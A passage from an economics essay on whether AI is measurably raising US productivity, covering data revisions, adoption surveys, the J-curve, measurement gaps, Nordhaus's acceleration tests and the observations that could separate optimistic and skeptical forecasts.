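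Revisions to productivity data can be as large as the effect economists are looking for. BLS first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, then raised the estimate to 4.9 percent. Earlier in the year, BLS lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

One prominent argument for an AI boom shows the danger of relying on early GDP figures. In a February 2026 article described by Imas, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote that employers had created fewer jobs than previously thought, while GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7 percent in late 2025. The latest figure for that quarter is 0.2 percent. Business output held up better than GDP, so his conclusion may still be right, but GDP growth no longer supports it.

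### Why weak figures would not refute large task gains

AI could be far cheaper than people at many tasks and still barely affect total output if firms rarely use it. In a 2024 survey that Imas reviews, American workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5 to 6 percent of their hours. But only 23 percent of people had used it for work in the previous week, so the saving across all workers was about 1.4 percent of hours. Output may have risen by less than that, because some people may have spent the saved time resting.

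AI use has since become common but not intensive. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI, but over 80 percent saw no effect on productivity or employment in the past three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes AI use at US firms as widespread but shallow, with measured gains smaller than executives perceive.

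If this defence is right, the firms and workers who use AI most should already be pulling ahead of others. The information sector's growth fits that prediction. So does a Goldman Sachs analysis reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg 2026), which found no link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of about 30 percent in two uses. But Humlum and Vestergaard found essentially no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records up to the end of 2024, even among intensive users, and could rule out effects above 2 percent. That result is only modest evidence against large gains today, because workers can produce more without earning more and the tools of 2024 were much weaker.

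A second defence is that firms are still reorganising. Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of output a year. Ten employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity, because they don't count the new way of working as output. Two years later, the same 100 people produce $12 million, and measured productivity jumps. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this decline and recovery the productivity J-curve.

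"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting the unrecorded investments firms made alongside computers and software would make the level of total factor productivity 15.9 percent higher than official figures. If that gap built up over 20 years, official figures understated growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, which is more than the entire effect of AI in several forecasts.

Forecasters can use the J-curve to excuse bad results for a very long time. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked on the missing gains from computers, and Highfill and Samuels note that economists took about 13 years to agree that computers had contributed significantly to growth. The gains from electricity took around 30 years to appear. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should therefore say in advance how long reorganisation will take.

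The J-curve theory also makes predictions that economists can check sooner. Firms that invest more in training and new systems should gain more from AI. Aldasoro and colleagues found this in data on more than 12,000 European firms, where adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average, and by 5.9 percentage points more for each additional percentage point spent on training. If firms that finished reorganising several years ago are still no more productive than similar firms without AI, the theory is a poor explanation.

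Bottlenecks are a third reason for slow growth. In the 80-year example, growth averaged only about 3 to 4 percent a year for the first 40 years, even though AI did its tasks for free. This explanation fails if AI takes over most tasks in an industry and the remaining work does not take up a growing share of time and cost.

A decline in the gains from older technology can also hide a gain from AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that recent growth still includes gains from earlier information technology, which are fading. If their contribution to annual growth falls by 0.3 percentage points while AI adds 0.3, total growth doesn't change. To test this explanation, economists would have to estimate the older gains separately instead of assuming whatever decline makes the numbers fit.

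### Why strong figures would not confirm them

Suppose AI was adding 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. It could be doing so by cutting costs by 27 percent on a further 1.5 percent of spending each year, or by 90 percent on a further 0.44 percent. λ is about 1.4 in the first case and 10 in the second. Economists couldn't use national figures to tell which case was true, although the two have very different implications once AI can do most work.

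Faster growth may also be temporary. Baily and colleagues compare three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, and then its contribution to growth ended. The electric dynamo led to many further inventions, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues find evidence that generative AI resembles the dynamo and the microscope, but growth during the first years of adoption would look much the same in all three cases.

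Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have a $400 bet on productivity growth this decade (Marketplace 2025). Brynjolfsson wins if it averages more than 1.8 percent a year. It has averaged 2.3 percent so far, so he will win unless it averages less than about 0.8 percent for the rest of the decade. Since much of the improvement came before firms adopted generative AI, he could win even if AI contributes very little.

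### What output statistics can miss

A task that becomes nearly free counts for less in total output. Suppose a task accounts for 5 percent of spending, its price halves every year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. The first halving raises output by about 3 percent. By the tenth, the task's share of spending has fallen to about 0.2 percent, and that halving adds only 0.14 percent. The small figure is correct and is consistent with machines that are still improving.

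Free services cause economic statistics to understate gains. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 and gets equally good advice from a free AI assistant, recorded spending on advice falls by $300. Once the family spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other work, recorded output returns to its old level, even though the family has the same advice and an extra $300 worth of other things.

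Quality improvements are also hard to record. Highfill and Samuels say that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI, and that constant-quality prices for AI services are difficult to measure. If a $20 subscription buys a much better model than last year's, treating the price as unchanged misses the improvement. This error affects GDP most when households buy the service. When a business buys it, statisticians underestimate both the AI company's output and the business's inputs, so the errors largely cancel out in GDP.

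Past measurement errors suggest how much growth from AI the official data could miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. In 1996, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that official figures overstated consumer inflation by 1.1 points a year, with about 0.6 points of that due to new and better products. If free AI services were worth ten times as much as Facebook and spread as quickly, they could add 0.5 to 1.1 points a year that GDP would miss. An omission of that size would be enough to change the ranking of the forecasts in the first table, but far too small to hide growth of 30 percent.

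### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were about to make growth accelerate sharply. In his model, information technology replaces other inputs so easily that people spend a growing share of income on it as it gets cheaper. Only two of his seven tests were positive, and extrapolating from those two put the acceleration about a century or more away.

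Figures from 2026 allow a rough update of several of the tests.

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Latest US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | 2.3% a year since 2019, close to the average since 1947 | Weak |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Hourly pay rose 0.7% in a year after inflation | Negative |
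| Capital goods get cheaper more quickly | Memory chips and some other data centre inputs have become more expensive | Negative |
| Investment rises relative to output | Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, but private investment outside computing has fallen | Mixed |

The fall in labour's share is the strongest signal in the table, but it is not specific to AI. BLS also reports that profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 percent in a year. Firms can raise profits by charging higher markups as well as by replacing workers with machines.

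The tests could also miss a different kind of acceleration. Nordhaus's signs appear gradually when technology is a good substitute for other inputs (σ above 1). When σ is below 1, cheap computing takes a falling share of spending, as it has in the United States since 2000, until machines take over nearly all the bottleneck tasks. Growth could then speed up with little warning. Negative results are therefore better evidence against Nordhaus's mechanism than against explosive growth in general.

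### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Surveys can separate disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about its economic effects by asking all respondents to assume the same abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2026 study of economists, AI experts and experienced forecasters. In the study's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow about 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s.

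If growth ran at 3.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent for 20 years, output would end up about a third higher. That is a large gain, but 3.5 percent is less than a quarter of the growth rate that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches by 2030. Survey respondents also disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The values of λ and σ, and the speed of adoption, are therefore at least as important to the dispute as forecasts of AI's abilities.

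The forecasts are weak evidence about who is right, because nobody has a record of predicting growth under such conditions. Executives may be a better guide to the next few years. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 points a year. That annual gain is about four times Acemoglu's estimate and half of Haskel's highest estimate.

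### Observations that would separate the views soonest

Data on particular kinds of work could be informative years before data on total output. Customer service is a good candidate because firms can count the requests they resolve and record what they spend on staff, software and checking. The fall in the cost of each properly resolved request gives λ directly. The change in total spending on customer service then helps to estimate σ.

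Suppose the cost per customer service request falls by 90 percent, so λ is 10. If σ is 0.5, spending on customer service should fall by about two thirds relative to spending on other work. If σ is 1, relative spending should stay the same. If λ is only 1.3 and σ is 0.5, relative spending should fall by 12 percent. Economists would have to follow the same set of tasks over time, because new uses of AI could otherwise make spending look stable.

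| Observation | Small task gains | Large gains, σ below 1 | Large gains, σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of AI-made services, at equal quality | Falls slightly | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |
| Share of spending on the automated tasks | Changes little | Falls | Rises |
| Pay for the remaining human tasks | Changes little | Rises faster than output | Rises more slowly than output |

Large savings should show up in prices wherever companies compete. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) finds that prices have tended to fall relative to others in industries with unusually fast productivity growth. AI has not yet lowered overall inflation, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, possibly because of added AI features. This is some evidence that large savings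 have not yet reached customers, although software may have improved by more than its price rose.

Pay is harder to interpret. If many office workers retrain as electricians, for example, electricians' pay may hardly rise, even though output grows more than it would have without the retraining. So economists need to track how many people enter these jobs as well as what the jobs pay.

Job losses in occupations exposed to AI are much weaker evidence of the size of the gain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 15 to 16 percent relative to others by September 2025. Frank and colleagues found that conditions in such jobs began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so AI may not be the only cause. Even if AI replaced all of those workers, it could be "so-so automation", which saves firms almost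 nothing.
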